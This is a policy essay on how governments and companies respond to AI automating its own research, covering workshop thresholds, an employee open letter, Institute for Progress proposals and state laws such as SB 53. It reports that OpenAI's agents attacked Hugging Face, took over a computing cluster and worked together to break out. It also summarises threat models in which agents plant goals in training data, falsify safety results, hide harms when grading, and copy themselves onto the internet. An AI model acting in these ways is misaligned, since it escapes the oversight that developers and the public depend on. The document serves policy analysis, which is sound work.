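The worry about lawyers is plausible but has less support, because it comes from people who knew what companies had told the government and could not know what companies had withheld. Informal sharing also leaves the public uninformed, and a company can stop whenever it likes. A company also can't share what it hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack that ended a week earlier. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July, so even an official with excellent contacts at OpenAI would probably have heard about it from the victim first.

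California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin 2025), providing a partial test of whether disclosure laws make companies go silent. Over the following eleven months, companies published more about the automation of their research than ever before, and Anthropic let METR examine internal records. The law did not stop companies from publishing, but it did not require them to disclose this information either. Outsiders also can't tell whether private conversations with officials became more guarded.

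The argument is therefore strongest against a law that lists research metrics in detail, and much weaker against a duty to report accidents. Companies have the most reason to hide accidents, and a duty to report them won't go out of date as a benchmark does.

### An earlier workshop's thresholds and safeguards

The CSET report's two main concerns, less human oversight and less time to react, come from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum and 11 co-authors published it in April 2025, three months before CSET's workshop. The paper came out of a two-day workshop of 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in several jurisdictions. Six of the 13 authors worked at Chinese universities or organisations. The group reached general agreement on two thresholds and four recommendations.

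A developer reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether doing without AI agents in its software research would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and assure their safety, even as AI takes over this work.
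2. Developers should have robust tools to detect internal AI agents that egregiously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs or researching weapons of mass destruction.

Threshold Two is the point at which AI agents can dramatically accelerate improvement in catastrophic capabilities. They must be able to reach such capabilities quickly, for example within a year. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must need less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. By then:

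3. Developers should rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of capabilities that AI-accelerated research produced.
4. Developers should have security strong enough to stop both people and AI systems, inside or outside the company, from stealing their critical AI software.

Clymer and colleagues fill in steps that the CSET report leaves out, including how misaligned agents might exploit automated research. They describe agents that plant dangerous goals in the training data they write for the next model, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour when grading other systems. They also say control could become hard to recover if an agent copied its own software onto the internet, acquired resources and kept improving itself for months or years. They advise developers not to rely on AI systems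 to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

The group could agree on all this partly because its recommendations are conditional. Someone who expects automation in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can both accept that a company should understand its own training process by the time AI does most of the work. Clymer and colleagues allow that nobody may ever cross Threshold Two. They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the thresholds are not binding. The participants also started from a red line that scientists had already proposed, whereas CSET had invited people who disputed whether the danger was real. None of the authors lists a leading American AI company as an employer, so few of those who agreed would have had to pay for the safeguards.

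The thresholds were conditional but still had some use. Threshold One depends on how many staff a company would give up to keep its agents. When OpenAI put nearly the same question to its researchers in autumn 2026, the median answer was 40% of their team, a little below the half in the definition. This suggests that the company should by then have had the tools in the second recommendation, though it doesn't show that OpenAI as a whole was close to the threshold. According to the Institute for Progress, the OpenAI models behind the July attack had taken over one of the company's own computing clusters. Clymer and colleagues thought that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and two years from their publication would be April 2027.

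### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argue that society may therefore need a way to gain time, but that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, and the total later passed 1,300. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

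The letter is stronger evidence of concern than the "broad consensus" of CSET's workshop, because the signatories give their names and work on these systems. It is not strong evidence that automation is close, because it contains no data. The signatories also have conflicting interests, since a slowdown would cost their employers money but an agreed pace might protect whoever is already ahead.

So many people could sign partly because the letter asks for little immediately. The news site The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, notes that it does not call for a stop or a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the request, describes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as preparation for future coordination. The personal comments on the letter's website show the range of views among signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes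 a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wants to slow it down. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the company Inherent, wants time to understand how AI will change society. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea and Meta declined to comment. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories' talk of "doom" on the same day that his chief scientist signed the letter. In September, Amodei (2026) went beyond the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models.

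### The Institute for Progress's answer

Nine days after the letter, the Institute for Progress published a reply, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Tim Fist had summarised CSET's 2023 regulation workshops with Toner, and Saif Khan was among the six organisers and lead drafters of CSET's 2026 report. They and five colleagues identify three claims in the letter and assess each.

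The first claim is that companies are close to fully automating AI research. Fist and colleagues think this is uncertain but find some empirical support for it. They cite METR's time horizons and an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Given five to seven days each, the company's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. Fist and colleagues are less sure that automation was already speeding up AI progress in general. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that it was, but as of August Epoch AI's did not. METR's estimate in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled has since strengthened the case, at least for Anthropic.

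The second claim is that automated research would pose serious risks. Fist and colleagues support it with mostly qualitative arguments about attacks outpacing defences, loss of control, and the company that automates first gaining too much power. They find these arguments plausible if research accelerates. Their wording on loss of control became firmer after August. In the first edition, they used the phrase "more speculatively" when discussing a model with harmful tendencies being put in full charge of building its successors. Toner and colleagues had used the same phrase about misalignment. In a later edition, the Institute for Progress dropped the phrase and described in more detail how OpenAI's models had worked together to break out.

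The third claim is that an option to "pace" is the right response. Fist and colleagues consider the word too vague to judge, so they define it themselves. Under their definition, the government would identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely or into research on safety and resilience. Fist and Khan argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, a shorter version for the newsletter Noahpinion, that with good preparation AI might even improve faster than it does today. Pacing in this sense would allow much more acceleration than Amodei seems to want.

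Their 23 recommendations are meant to be worthwhile even if the danger never appears. The main ones are:

- *State capacity*: CAISI would get at least $84 million a year, send staff to work inside AI companies and have a direct line to a senior official.
- *Guidelines*: CAISI would write rules for managing very rapid progress, including risk thresholds and required levels of human oversight.
- *Verification*: A consortium of government and industry would develop ways to check how others use their computing power.
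- *Resilience*: Agencies would invest in defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- *The American lead*: Congress would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and make it easier to build power plants and data centres.
- *Diplomacy*: The United States would use its new AI dialogue with China to discuss shared guidelines and verification.

The proposals on verification go furthest beyond the CSET report, which does not cover how rivals could trust each other to slow down. Metering a data centre's electricity use might show whether it is training models or only running them. Inspectors could rerun a small random sample of the computations and compare the results with what the owner declared. A trusted AI system could examine secret records, report only whether the owner had kept to the agreement, and then erase what it had seen. None of these methods is mature,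 and the Institute counts barely 50 people in the world working on them. It suggests a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about small computing clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat.

The Institute also makes a choice that CSET had left open. It wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. Sharing data on trends, such as how much research AI does, would stay voluntary. This resembles the division between accidents and metrics, but the Institute doesn't explain it well. It argues that commercial concerns about trend data are manageable and that the public interest outweighs them, which sounds like an argument for requiring companies to share the data.

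Some of the recommendations are also in tension with each other. The Institute estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead of China in AI and could, in the best case, extend its lead to more than two years. It argues that a longer lead would give American companies time to be careful and diplomats more leverage. But Chinese officials might see little reason to discuss slowing down with a government that was trying to extend its lead. Anyone who wants less AI progress would also hesitate to call new data centres a low-regret measure.

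The thresholds come only slightly closer to having consequences than those of Clymer's group. Crossing one would lead the government and companies to consider moving resources. The Institute says it is not yet asking anyone to commit to particular guidelines.

### What the laws require

No American law that the Institute examined requires companies to say how far they have automated AI research. SB 53, the best-documented of these laws, comes close in places. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws maintained by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. The strictest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal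 use of models and from models that get around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing.

A company could do all this without disclosing what share of its research AI carries out. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments took these assessments out of the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. Other amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law lets state officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries.

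The duty to report incidents is narrow. The Institute concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers might disagree about whether OpenAI's agents met that description.

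The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Institute finds that the act, like SB 53, requires a framework that covers internal use but has no requirements specific to automated research. The Institute names only California and New York in discussing state laws, so its review doesn't show whether Illinois's SB 315 requires more.

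Toner and colleagues wrote in January that the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, like SB 53, does little to reveal the indicators they had in mind. Information that companies give under European rules might not become public, because the EU's AI Act requires disclosure to regulators, while California requires publication, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might learn a good deal about automated research, but the reported terms do not require anyone to publish it.

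The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, comes closest to a requirement. It would make companies report on an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. A company might argue that a model doing research on its orders was not unprompted, and so did not need to be reported. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours.

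### Which options governments and companies have taken up

| CSET's option | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of indicators | Companies publish some voluntarily |
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California for employees; a federal bill is pending |
| Rules for internal deployment | California's law is in force and New York's follows in January; federal bills are pending |
| Resilience | Companies use new models to find and repair software flaws; no agreed plan exists for a sudden jump in capabilities |
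| Compute controls | Chip controls continue, but the US has approved some sales of powerful chips to China |
| Intelligence collection | The Institute for Progress has proposed a joint group of agencies; any existing work is secret |
| Open-weight models | About eight months behind the frontier, by the Institute's estimate |

CSET can take little credit for the legislation. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, four months before the workshop report came out, and the federal whistleblower bill dates from May 2025. The report's influence is clearer in the Institute's list of what companies should disclose, which includes nearly all of CSET's 14 indicators and credits CSET's findings.

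Resilience has advanced furthest in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the government's 30-day early access programme let defenders use new models to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same abilities. The Institute considers resilience much harder to achieve in biology, where protecting a population against a new virus is not as simple as patching software.

Compute policy has partly moved the other way. The Institute criticizes the government for approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and letting Chinese companies rent better chips through cloud services abroad. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill the Institute supports, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.
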